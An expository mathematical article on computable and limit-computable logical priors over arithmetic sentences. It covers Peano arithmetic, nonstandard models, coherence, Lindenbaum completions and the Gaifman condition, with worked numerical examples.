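# Convergence to mathematical truth under computable logical priors

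## Arithmetic sentences, truth and proof

A logical prior is an assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences, made before anyone has proved or refuted them. The idea comes from inductive logic, a branch of philosophy and mathematics that studies reasoning from evidence by attaching probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, trace two demands on such a system to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published from 1956 on. The language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, so it should at least contain arithmetic, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable by a machine. These demands conflict. For example, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that if a computable process has beliefs that obey the laws of probability and becomes certain of every true sentence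 of one simple kind, it must end up disbelieving some true sentences of a slightly more complex kind.

The standard example of the simple kind is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it as of September 2026, but computers have confirmed it in a very large number of cases. *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives the peer-reviewed verification record as 4 × 10^18 and describes a program that checks every even number up to 10^13 in under an hour on a single graphics card. For each even number up to 10^13, one of the two primes can be 3,917 or smaller, so these cases don't come close to failing.

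Suppose a reasoner watches these checks go on without end and never sees a failure. Should its probability for Goldbach's conjecture climb towards 1, or should it always leave some probability for a counterexample further out? The question is difficult because the usual axioms of arithmetic do not quite determine which numbers are being checked. Otherwise it would seem that the probability should climb towards 1, since the conjecture is only about those numbers.

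### Peano arithmetic and its models

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of first-order axioms for the natural numbers. "First-order" means that "for all" and "there is" range over numbers, not over sets of numbers. The vocabulary of PA has symbols for 0, the successor operation S (add one), addition, multiplication and "less than". Every natural number has a name in this vocabulary, called its numeral. For example, the numeral for 3 is S(S(S(0))).

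A few axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) determine the results of calculations: zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, x + S(y) = S(x + y), and two similar equations for multiplication. The rest are induction axioms, one for each property that a formula can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but a program can decide whether a given sentence is one of them. So a program can also check any proof from PA line by line, and a program that runs forever can eventually print each theorem of PA.

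A model of PA is a collection of objects, with operations to match the symbols, in which all the axioms hold. The standard model is the ordinary natural numbers, and calling an arithmetic sentence true means that it holds in the standard model.

PA also has nonstandard models. Suppose we add a new symbol c to the language, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction from the extended theory would use only finitely many of the new axioms, say those up to c > 1,000, and the ordinary numbers satisfy those if c is 1,001. The theory is therefore consistent, so by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model, in which c must be larger than every numeral. This model starts with a copy of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, continues with "infinite" elements such as c, and satisfies every axiom of PA, including induction. As Mercier and colleagues point out, the standard model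 is the only one in which the numerals name every element.

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA does not prove it. Then the conjecture fails in some model of PA. Every ordinary even number above 2 is still a sum of two primes in that model, because the model contains the ordinary numbers with their usual addition. The counterexample is an infinite element, so checking the ordinary even numbers one by one would never reach it.

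Theories can have the same defect. Call a theory omega-inconsistent if, for some property φ, it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on for every numeral, and also proves that some number lacks φ. This sounds like a plain contradiction, but it need not be one. A proof is finite and can cite only finitely many of the instances, while the alleged counterexample can always lie beyond them. A reasoner who held such a theory would accept every single instance of a universal sentence and still insist on an exception somewhere. First-order logic has no rule against this. (Nonstandard models do not all lead to such theories. Some of them agree with the ordinary numbers on every sentence in the language.)

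A completion of PA is a consistent theory that contains PA and proves or disproves every arithmetic sentence. The set of all true arithmetic sentences is one completion, and there are infinitely many others, some of them omega-inconsistent. A probability distribution over sentences is coherent if it gives PA's theorems probability 1 and is additive over sentences that PA proves mutually exclusive. Such a distribution is equivalent to a probability measure over completions.

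### A ladder of sentences

Goldbach's conjecture has the form "for all n, R(n)", where R is a condition that a program can check for any given n. For an even number n, the program only has to try the primes below n. Logicians sort arithmetic sentences by how "for all" and "there is" alternate in front of such a condition. Σ marks sentences that begin with "there is", Π marks those that begin with "for all", and a number counts the alternating blocks of quantifiers.

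| Class | Form | Example | What a finite search can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is n with R(n) | a given program halts | confirm it, never refute it |
| Π1 (universal) | for all n, R(n) | Goldbach's conjecture | refute it, never confirm it |
| Σ2 | there is m such that for all n, R(m, n) | a given program halts on only finitely many inputs | neither |
| Π2 | for all m there is n with R(m, n) | the twin prime conjecture | neither |

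A program halts if there is a step by which it has stopped, and anyone can check a proposed step by running the program that far. "This program halts on only finitely many inputs" is Σ2 because it means there is a bound m such that, for every input beyond m and every number of steps, the program has not stopped on that input within that many steps. The two "for every"s count as one block because a single number can encode both the input and the number of steps. Negating a sentence swaps Σ and Π, so "this program halts on infinitely many inputs" is Π2.

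The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many primes p have p + 2 prime as well or, as a Π2 sentence, that for every N there is a prime p above N with p + 2 also prime. Checking cases gives much weaker evidence for it than for Goldbach. Finding another pair of twin primes does not confirm the conjecture, and a long stretch without any does not refute it, because the next pair may lie further out. Some Π2 sentences of this family have proofs. In 2014 a collaboration of mathematicians proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), an interview with the statistician Weijie Su, reports Su's claim to have lowered this bound to 186 with the help of an AI model. Su adds that number theorists should have the last word on the details of the proof, and that a proof of the conjecture itself remains far off.

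These sentences are Π2 because nothing limits how far one must search for the next pair. The stronger claim that, for every N above 3, a twin pair lies between N and 2^N is only Π1, because a program can check each N with a bounded search, and a single failure would refute the claim.

### What PA proves and what it misses

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1-completeness. If "there is an n with R(n)" is true, then some particular number, say 28, satisfies R. Checking R(28) is a finite calculation, and PA can prove each step from its axioms for addition and multiplication. One more line proves that there is an n with R(n). The same reasoning applies to single instances of universal sentences. For example, if 28 is the sum of two primes, PA proves that it is.

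PA therefore also refutes every false universal sentence, because a false one has a counterexample that PA can verify. But no single calculation establishes a true universal sentence, so a proof needs a general argument, typically by induction, and PA's axioms may not support one.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) is the classic example of a true statement that PA cannot prove. A Gödel numbering gives each formula and each proof its own number, called its Gödel code. Claims about proofs then become claims about numbers, and "PA is consistent" becomes the universal sentence "for all n, n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from PA". A program can check the condition for any given n by decoding n. The sentence is true because PA's axioms hold of the ordinary numbers, rules of proof lead from truths only to truths, and 0 = 1 is false. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that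 if PA is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence.

One can therefore add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA without creating a contradiction. The resulting theory is omega-inconsistent, because it proves for each numeral that this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and it also proves that some number does. In any model of the theory, the supposed proof has an infinite code.

A consistent theory that contains PA can deny a true universal sentence, but it can never assert a false one, because PA already refutes every false universal sentence. This asymmetry matters when assigning probabilities to sentences. It also means that a proof that PA neither proves nor refutes Goldbach's conjecture would show that the conjecture is true.

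### Guesses that settle down

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. But a simple procedure eventually gives the right answer for any given program. At stage s, it runs the program for s steps, and the guess is "yes" if the program has stopped and "no" otherwise. The table shows the guesses for three programs. A halts at step 7, B halts at step 500,000, and C never halts. The last row applies the same method to a compound question.

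| Question | Stage 1 | Stage 10 | Stage 1,000 | Stage 1,000,000 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does A halt? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does B halt? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Does C halt? | no | no | no | no | no |
| Does A halt while B does not? | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Each row changes only finitely often and then stays at the right answer. A question, set or function is limit-computable when some program produces successive guesses that converge to the right value in this way. For a probability, the guesses are fractions that approach the true value.

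Nothing signals when the process has converged. At stage 1,000 the rows for B and C are identical, although one is about to change and the other never will. A "yes" to a plain halting question is final, but the "yes" to the compound question lasts for half a million steps and then turns out to be wrong. Mercier and colleagues conclude that a probability we can only approach in this way is no use to finite reasoners, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". That may be fair in practice, but the more generous notion of limit computability is the right one for proving impossibility, because whatever no limit-computable process can achieve, no ordinary computable process can achieve either.

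A set of numbers is Σ2 if a Σ2 formula defines it, Π2 if a Π2 formula defines it, and Δ2 if it is both. The limit-computable sets are exactly the Δ2 sets. It is easy to see that every limit-computable set is Δ2. If the guesses for n converge, the final answer is "yes" if and only if there is a stage after which all guesses are "yes", which is a Σ2 condition. Equivalently, the final answer is "yes" if and only if for every stage there is a later one with the guess "yes", which is a Π2 condition.

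For the other direction, suppose that membership and non-membership both have a Σ2 description, "there is an a such that for all b" followed by a checkable condition. A program can strike out each candidate for a, on either side, as soon as it finds a b that refutes it, and at every stage guess the side with the smallest remaining candidate. Only the correct side has a candidate that is never refuted. The program eventually strikes out every candidate smaller than the smallest such one, along with any equal candidate on the wrong side, and after that its guess does not change.

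### Self-reference and the limits of definability

Since sentences are coded as numbers, an arithmetic sentence can be about its own code. By the diagonal lemma, for any formula φ(x) about a number x, there is a sentence G such that PA proves "G if and only if φ(g)", where g is the code of G.

The construction substitutes a formula's own code into the formula. Let d(m) be the code of the sentence you get by taking the formula with code m and replacing its variable with the numeral for m. A program can compute d, so a formula of arithmetic can express it. Let f be the code of the formula φ(d(x)). Replacing x with the numeral for f gives the sentence φ(d(f)), and by the definition of d, d(f) is the code of that sentence.

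Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic truth is not definable in arithmetic follows quickly. Suppose some formula True(x) held of exactly the codes of true arithmetic sentences. Applying the diagonal lemma to "not True(x)" gives a sentence L that is true if and only if True does not hold of L's code, that is, if and only if L is not true. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists. Arithmetic truth is therefore not at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so it is not limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues state the theorem more generally, for every model of PA and not only the standard one.

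Tarski's theorem rules out a single arithmetic formula that defines truth for all arithmetic sentences. Truth for sentences of one fixed level can be defined, and for Π2 sentences the defining formula can itself be Π2. It cannot be Σ2, by Tarski's argument applied to Π2 sentences alone. Suppose a Σ2 formula θ(x) held of the code of a Π2 sentence exactly when that sentence was true. Then "not θ(x)" is Π2, and the diagonal lemma gives a Π2 sentence D that is true if and only if θ does not hold of D's code, hence if and only if D is false.

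The argument also works one level down and gives a second explanation of why PA is incomplete. The true universal sentences do not form a Σ1 set, but the universal sentences that PA proves do, because a sentence is a theorem exactly when a proof of it exists. So the two sets differ, and since PA proves no false sentences, there must be true universal sentences that it does not prove.

A program can converge to the correct truth value for every Π1 (universal) sentence, including Goldbach's conjecture and the consistency of PA, by guessing that each sentence is true until it finds a counterexample. No program can do the same for every Π2 sentence, a class that includes the twin prime conjecture. If one could, the set of true Π2 sentences would be Δ2 and therefore Σ2, which it is not.

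## Coherent probabilities and how a program can approach them

No program converges to the right truth value for every arithmetic sentence, so a reasoner has to settle for probabilities on at least some of them. Those probabilities should at least respect the logical relations between sentences.

### The axioms of coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, write the definition of coherence as two axioms for a function P that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1:

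1. P(φ) = 1 whenever PA proves φ.
2. P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The familiar rules of probability follow. A sentence and its negation exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. A sentence that PA refutes therefore has probability 0. If PA proves that φ implies ψ, then φ excludes "not ψ", so the probability of "φ or not ψ" is P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ). No probability exceeds 1, so P(φ) is at most P(ψ). Provably equivalent sentences therefore have equal probability. Other papers start from different but equivalent lists of rules. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) uses four, and *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses three.

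A standard defence of the axioms is that a reasoner who violates them will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose a reasoner has probability 0.6 for Goldbach's conjecture and also 0.6 for its negation. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the conjecture is true, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 20 cents either way. Yuan notes that this defence sets too high a standard for a reasoner who has not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, because the bet that guarantees a loss may depend on a proof they have never seen.

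Coherence is a very strong requirement. For example, the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7 can be proved or refuted in PA by calculation, so a coherent distribution gives it probability 1 or 0, although nobody knows the digit and 1/10 seems the sensible estimate. Only sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes can get probabilities in between. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

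### Coherent distributions as random completions

The equivalence between coherent distributions and probability measures over completions of PA is a theorem that the logician Haim Gaifman proved in 1964.

It is easy to show that drawing a completion of PA at random, by any method, gives coherent probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability that the completion contains φ. Every completion contains every theorem of PA, so theorems get probability 1. If PA proves that φ and ψ exclude each other, no completion contains both, and a completion contains "φ or ψ" exactly when it contains one of them, so P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

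For the other direction, suppose P is coherent and list all the sentences as φ0, φ1, φ2, .... The forum post *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* describes a way to draw a completion from P. The procedure accepts φ0 with probability P(φ0) and otherwise accepts its negation. It then accepts φ1 or its negation with their conditional probabilities given the first choice, where P(ψ given χ) is P(χ and ψ) divided by P(χ). It continues down the list in the same way, conditioning on all earlier choices. The denominators cancel, so the probability of any finite run of choices is the probability that P gives to their conjunction. A run that PA refutes has probability 0, so with probability 1 the choices never contradict PA, and the result is a completion. By additivity, it contains each sentence φ with probability P(φ).

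This drawing procedure makes infinitely many choices, but axiom 2 concerns only two sentences at a time. Mercier and colleagues handle the infinite case with the compactness theorem for first-order logic. If infinitely many sentences, each implying the one before, cannot all hold in a single model of PA, then PA refutes one of them. That sentence has probability 0, so no probability is lost in the limit.

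Yuan reads the theorem to mean that a coherent reasoner is uncertain about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers, though the reasoner's probabilities do not distinguish between models that make the same sentences true. The axioms put no special weight on the standard model, so a reasoner can be coherent and still be certain that PA is inconsistent.

### Why no program computes a coherent distribution

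A program computes P if, given a sentence and a desired accuracy, it returns a fraction within that accuracy of the sentence's probability. If some program computed a coherent P, another program could use it to build a completion of PA, as follows.

The program goes through the list of sentences again, keeping a conjunction K of everything accepted so far, with P(K) > 0. At the start, K is a theorem such as 0 = 0. When φ comes up, the probabilities of "K and φ" and "K and not φ" add up to P(K), so at least one of them is positive. The program cannot always determine whether a probability is exactly 0, so it computes both to within 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, until one estimate is larger than its possible error. This must happen eventually, and it shows that the corresponding probability is positive. The program then accepts φ or not φ accordingly and moves on to the next sentence.

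The program never accepts a set of sentences that PA refutes, because such a set has probability 0. For every sentence, it accepts either the sentence or its negation, and it accepts every theorem because the negation of a theorem has probability 0. So the accepted sentences form a completion of PA, and the program can decide which sentences belong to it.

But no completion of PA is computable. A program that decided membership in one would answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes. No program H can do this, even if its answers to all other sentences are arbitrary. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "H answers no to D". If H answers "no", PA can verify this finite calculation and so proves D, and H should have answered "yes". If H answers "yes", PA can verify that too, so it proves "not D", and H should have answered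 "no". Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, state the general theorem that a consistent theory containing PA is incomplete if a program can list its theorems.

The argument that no program can compute coherent probabilities has to use both the axiom that gives theorems probability 1 and the axiom that forces refutable sentences to 0. Mercier and colleagues suggest a shorter explanation that uses only the first, saying that a function which gives every theorem probability 1 must be able to recognise theorems, and no program can do that. But the function that gives every sentence probability 1 also gives every theorem probability 1, and it is easy to compute.

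A program that assigns probabilities to all possible lists of truth values, including inconsistent ones, can't do much better. The forum post *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* claims without proof that every computable distribution of this kind gives the consistent lists a total probability of 0. The sentence D is enough to prove this. Suppose the completions of PA had positive total probability. By a standard theorem of measure theory, the probability of a completion would then exceed 2/3 given some finite beginning of a list. Given that beginning, theorems would have probability above 2/3 and refutable sentences below 1/3. Rounding these probabilities would give the program H, which cannot exist.

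Requiring only lower bounds instead of full computability doesn't help. Suppose a program produced lower bounds that converge to P(φ) for every φ. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), its lower bounds for P(not φ) would give upper bounds for P(φ). For example, if the program has established that P(φ) is at least 0.31 and P(not φ) is at least 0.68, then P(φ) lies between 0.31 and 0.32. Running the program until the gap is small enough would give P(φ) to any accuracy, so P would be computable. The same argument rules out convergence from above.

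### A completion that a program reaches in the limit

A limit-computable coherent distribution does exist. The simplest kind is a single completion of PA, with probability 1 for the sentences in it and 0 for the rest. The logician Adolf Lindenbaum's method for building a completion takes the sentences one at a time:

1. Start with PA.
2. If the next sentence on the list is consistent with everything accepted so far, accept it.
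3. Otherwise accept its negation, and go back to step 2.

The theory stays consistent throughout. If the accepted sentences rule out φ, they already prove "not φ", so accepting "not φ" adds nothing new. At the end of the list, every sentence has been through step 2 or step 3. The full theory is still consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of the accepted sentences and so would have appeared at some finite point.

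No program can carry out step 2 directly, because consistency is a claim about all proofs. But a program can guess which sentences to accept. At stage s, it goes through the first s sentences in order and accepts each one unless one of the first s proofs derives a contradiction from it and the sentences already accepted at that stage. At stage s + 1, it starts again with one more sentence and one more proof.

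The guess about φ0 can change only once, from "accept" to "reject". After it has settled, the guess about φ1 can also change only once more, and so on. For the first n sentences, the program changes its guesses on at most 2^n − 1 occasions, which is 1,023 for the first ten. So every guess eventually settles on the answer that Lindenbaum's method would give. But this bound doesn't limit when the changes happen, and the last one may come after an extremely long search.

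Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that this whole construction can be written as a formula of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues point out that the formula defines a complete and consistent theory, but PA cannot prove that it does.

The order of the list affects which sentences the construction accepts. PA doesn't refute the false sentence "PA is inconsistent", so the construction accepts it if it comes before "PA is consistent". *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories* (Chao and Seraji, 2016) puts a consistency statement first in its list, so its completion accepts that statement.

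Salehi and Seraji prove that a complete, consistent theory containing PA can have a Π1 set of axioms, meaning that a program could recognise every non-axiom in finite time. This is compatible with the picture above, because the completion itself is never a Π1 set. If a program could list every sentence outside a completion, it could also list every sentence inside it, since a sentence is inside exactly when its negation is outside. The completion would then be computable, which is impossible for a consistent completion of PA.

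The explanation is that the axioms can be rewritten. A sentence φ belongs to a limit-computable completion exactly when the guess is always "accept" from some stage k on. We can replace φ with the sentence "φ and k = k", which has the same consequences. A sentence of this form is on the new list of axioms exactly when the guess for φ is "accept" at every stage from k on. This is a universal condition because k can be read off the sentence, and finding a suitable k becomes part of the search for a proof.

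### Mixing completions and updating on a sentence

A single completion makes a poor prior because it assigns every sentence probability 0 or 1, so no evidence can change its probabilities. Mercier and colleagues instead run the construction several times from different starting points and average the results. Each starting point is PA plus a finite list of observations, such as "object 3 has property E". Purely arithmetical sentences would work just as well in place of the observations.

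Let C be the sentence "PA is consistent", and let C2 be the sentence "PA together with C is consistent". PA decides neither. It also proves that C2 implies C, because a contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in the larger theory too. This leaves three consistent combinations. Extend each of them to a completion by Lindenbaum's method, and choose weights that add up to 1:

| Completion | C | C2 | Weight before learning C | Weight after learning C |
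|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | true | true | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| T2 | true | false | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| T3 | false | false | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions that contain it. So P(C) = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and P(C2) = 1/2. If the reasoner then accepts C, conditioning removes T3 and divides the remaining weights by 3/4, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. The probability of C2 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Yuan similarly describes accepting that PA is consistent as excluding the models in which it is not.

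The mixture is limit-computable because a program can run the three constructions side by side and take the weighted average of their current guesses. Conditional probabilities are also limit-computable, since each is a ratio of two probabilities with a positive denominator. So the reasoner can approach their updated beliefs as well as their starting ones.

A finite mixture of completions gives probability 0 to any sentence that all of them deny, so the update is undefined if the reasoner learns such a sentence. Demski's prior avoids this by drawing sentences at random, one after another, and discarding any that contradict those already kept. Every consistent sentence has some chance of being drawn first, so it has positive probability.

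### What a limit-computable prior is worth

Mercier and colleagues state as theorems that coherent distributions exist at the Δ2 (limit-computable) level of the arithmetical hierarchy and that none exist at the Σ1 or Π1 level below it. So Δ2 is the lowest level at which a reasoner can have coherent beliefs about all of arithmetic.

Mercier and colleagues are disappointed with this result, because we can't tell when a limit-computable estimate is close, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on methods that are only guaranteed to work in the limit, but they don't think the comparison helps, because large-sample theory usually comes with a rate of convergence. A scientist can use that rate to work out roughly how many observations are enough, but nobody can work out how many stages of Lindenbaum's construction are enough.

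No program whose estimates converge to a coherent distribution can have a computable rate of convergence. If a computable rule gave, for each sentence and each accuracy, a stage by which the estimate was that accurate, running the program to that stage would compute the distribution, and no coherent distribution is computable. The forum post *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* contrasts Demski's prior, which is only limit-computable, with a prior due to Sam Eisenstat that a program can approximate by a known time. Eisenstat's prior must therefore give up some part of coherence with PA.

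Demski's program estimates the probability of a sentence A under his prior by drawing random sentences. It searches for contradictions among them for a time t and withdraws the latest sentence if it finds one. A run ends when A or "not A" comes up. The program repeats this many times with increasing t, and the share of runs that end in A converges to the prior probability of A.

Suppose PA proves A, but the proof is too long to find in time t. The program then treats A exactly as it would an unprovable sentence, and judges it by how well it fits the evidence, using whatever connections it can find in that time. If A is a universal sentence, its probability should tend to rise as more instances check out. Mathematicians treat open conjectures this way. The limiting distribution can't represent this, because it gives every theorem probability 1. Demski admits that the claim about rising probabilities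 can't be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

Mercier and colleagues want to use the early estimates as a guide to the limit, while Demski wants to use them as beliefs in their own right. The lack of a convergence rate rules out the first use, but does not obviously rule out the second.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the second use has its own problem, because coherence in the limit puts no constraint on any finite stage. A program could give probability 0.99 to the claim about digit number 10^100 of π until it had finished computing the digit, and only then switch to 1 or 0. Its limit would be coherent, but its estimate would be useless until the computation finished. More generally, one can replace the first million stages of any approximation with arbitrary numbers without changing the limit. The coherence of the limit is therefore no evidence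 about whether Demski's early estimates are reasonable. If they are, it is because of how his program samples and checks sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a stronger condition, inductive coherence, which links the stages to one another. If a fast program (one that runs in polynomial time) prints a sequence of theorems, one for each n, then the probability that stage n gives to the nth theorem must approach 1 as n grows. For large n, the approximation must therefore give the nth theorem a high probability about as soon as the program can print it, possibly long before the approximation could find a proof, which may be extremely long. There are similar requirements for sentences that are provably equivalent or mutually exclusive. Garrabrant and colleagues modify Demski's prior and prove that the new version meets the condition and has a coherent limit.

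Inductive coherence is also a condition on limits, so changing the first million stages doesn't affect whether it holds. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the obvious probability of 1/10 that a distant digit of π is, say, 7. The later criterion of logical induction does give such estimates, and *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that the limiting beliefs of a program that meets it are coherent.

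## The Gaifman condition

A distribution can be coherent and still give probability 1 to every instance of a universal sentence and probability 0 to the sentence itself. For example, this happens with "PA is consistent" if the distribution puts all its probability on one completion of PA that contains "PA is inconsistent".

In 1964 Gaifman stated a condition that rules this out. It has two halves, which must hold for every formula φ(x):

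- P(for all x, φ(x)) is the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) and … and φ(n)).
- P(there is x with φ(x)) is the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) or … or φ(n)).

The universal and existential forms of the Gaifman condition are equivalent by negation. Under any coherent distribution, "for all x, φ(x)" is at most as probable as any finite conjunction of its instances, because it implies each of these conjunctions. Adding instances to a conjunction never makes it more probable, so the probabilities approach a limit as the conjunction grows. The Gaifman condition also requires the universal sentence to be at least as probable as this limit.

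Suppose we draw a completion of PA at random from P. The difference between the limit of P(φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) as n → ∞ and P(∀x φ(x)) is the probability of drawing a completion that contains φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but also contains ∃x ¬φ(x). Since there are only countably many formulas, the Gaifman condition holds exactly when the omega-inconsistent completions have total probability 0.

The name comes from Scott and Krauss's *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* (1966), which extended Gaifman's work to a language with infinitely long sentences. In such a language, "φ(0) and φ(1) and φ(2) and …" is a single sentence with its own probability. Howson's *Can logic be combined with probability?* (2009) describes Gaifman's work and this extension as the seminal work on a model theory for probability, in which consistency and consequence have definitions parallel to those of ordinary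 logic.

### Worlds in which every object has a name

The motive for the condition is easiest to see outside pure arithmetic. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) adds "empirical" symbols to the language of arithmetic so that it can express scientific hypotheses. For example, E(13) might mean that toss number 13 of a coin lands heads. In every possible world the objects are the natural numbers, with the usual addition and multiplication, and worlds differ only in which numbers E is true of. Every object therefore has a numeral, so "every toss lands heads" is true exactly when all its instances are.

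Mercier and colleagues think the Gaifman condition is natural for an inductive logic, even for someone who suspects that there are more objects than we have names for. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty should remain once all observations are in. Someone with practical aims may care only about the objects we will come across, which we can number as we meet them.

They also give a short proof that the Gaifman condition follows once the domain contains only named objects:

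1. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true.
2. Since every object has a name, "there is x with φ(x)" is true in exactly those worlds where φ(0) is true, or φ(1) is true, or φ(2) is true, and so on.
3. The probability of an infinite union of sets of worlds is the limit of the probabilities of the finite unions.

Step 3 is countable additivity, which is an extra assumption here. When we allowed all models of PA, it followed from the compactness theorem. Compactness fails if we keep only the worlds in which every element has a name. In such a world, "something is not E", E(0), E(1), E(2) and so on can't all be true, although any finite number of them can.

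A distribution over these worlds can therefore satisfy the finite rules of probability but violate the Gaifman condition. Let world k be the one in which every number is E except k. Because there are countably many sentences, we can choose an infinite sequence of k's along which the truth value of every sentence eventually stops changing. We first find an infinite set of k's on which the first sentence has a constant truth value, then an infinite subset on which the second sentence does too, and so on, and we take a new number from each set. Let P(φ) be 1 if φ is eventually true along this sequence and 0 if it is eventually false. Every sentence that is true in all worlds gets probability 1, and P is additive. Each E(n) has probability 1 because k eventually exceeds n, but "everything is E" has probability 0 because it is false in every world k. The effect is like drawing the exception at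 random from all the numbers, with an equal chance for each.

Mercier and colleagues take countable additivity from Gaifman and Snir, but Gaifman and Snir derive it for distributions that already meet the Gaifman condition. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) work in higher-order logic, where one can also quantify over properties and functions. They note in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that without compactness, countable additivity has to come from the Gaifman condition. So a named domain is a good reason to accept the condition only for someone who also accepts countable additivity.

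### Two priors for one predicate

A numerical example shows how the condition affects learning. A reasoner checks a new predicate E on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and finds that it has held for every number so far. Here are two priors they might have started with.

The first prior gives weight 0.5 to "everything is E" and weight 0.5 to the hypothesis that a fair coin decides separately whether each number is E. After n positive instances, the weight of the coin hypothesis falls to 0.5 × 2^-n before renormalizing, so the probability that everything is E is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2^-n) = 1 / (1 + 2^-n).

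The second prior also gives weight 0.5 to "everything is E", but it gives only 0.4 to the coin. The remaining 0.1 goes to the hypothesis that every numeral names an E but some unnamed object is not E. We can think of this object as an infinite element c of a nonstandard model. Adding induction axioms for E would not exclude the hypothesis, because induction requires only that any exceptions include a least one, and c is the least. After n positive instances, the probability that everything is E is 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2^-n).

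| Positive instances | Prior without a hidden exception | Prior with a hidden exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.769 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.833 |
| limit | 1 | 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833 |

The prior with the hidden exception violates the Gaifman condition. The probability that the first n numbers are all E tends to 0.6, but the probability that everything is E is 0.5. Checking named objects never gives evidence against the hidden exception, so its weight of 0.1 never shrinks relative to the 0.5.

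"Everything is E" implies its instances, so its probability after n positive instances is P(everything is E) divided by P(the first n are E). Hutter and colleagues prove that this ratio tends to 1 as n grows if and only if the Gaifman condition holds for E and "everything is E" has positive prior probability.

Both requirements are needed. A reasoner who is certain that independent fair coin flips decide which numbers are E satisfies the Gaifman condition, but gives "every number is E" probability 0. After a million positive instances, they still give the next one probability 1/2 and are still certain that some number is not E. Hutter and colleagues make the same point with ravens. If the prior treats each raven's colour as an independent coin flip, no number of black ravens will support "all ravens are black".

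The hidden exception hardly matters to a reasoner who only wants to predict the next instance. After ten positive instances, the prior with the hidden exception assigns a probability of about 0.9997 to E holding of the eleventh number, and this probability also tends to 1 as positive instances accumulate. The two priors disagree permanently only about an object that the reasoner will never examine. The Gaifman condition is therefore needed to learn that a universal sentence is true, but not to predict its instances.

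The condition also depends on which names the language provides. Hutter and colleagues consider adding an operator for "the unique x such that …". The reasoner could then name the hidden exception as "the unique object that is not E". The Gaifman condition would have to count this name among the instances, and checking only the numerals would no longer confirm a universal claim about the numbers. Hutter and colleagues say they do not know how to avoid this problem, and they leave the operator out of their logic.

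### In pure arithmetic the condition leaves only the truth

The hidden exception had weight because the prior allowed different answers about which numbers are E. A sentence of pure arithmetic has only one truth value in the standard model, and the Gaifman condition is much more demanding for such sentences. If a coherent distribution satisfies the condition for every arithmetic formula, it assigns probability 1 to every true arithmetic sentence and 0 to every false one.

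The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers. Any arithmetic sentence is logically equivalent to one whose quantifiers all come before a checkable condition, and a coherent prior assigns equivalent sentences the same probability. The proof therefore only has to consider sentences of this form.

1. Suppose that the sentence has no quantifiers in front. PA can settle it by a finite calculation, and PA proves only truths, so coherence gives the sentence probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
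2. Suppose that the claim holds for sentences with k quantifiers in front, and take a true sentence "there is x with φ(x)" with k + 1. Some instance, say φ(28), is true and has probability 1 by assumption. It implies the longer sentence, which therefore also has probability 1.
3. If "there is x with φ(x)" is false, every instance is false and has probability 0. A finite disjunction of instances is at most as probable as the sum of their probabilities, so it also has probability 0. By the Gaifman condition, the probability of the longer sentence is the limit of these zeros.
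4. "For all x, φ(x)" is the negation of "there is x that lacks φ", so its probability is 1 minus a value that steps 2 and 3 have already settled.

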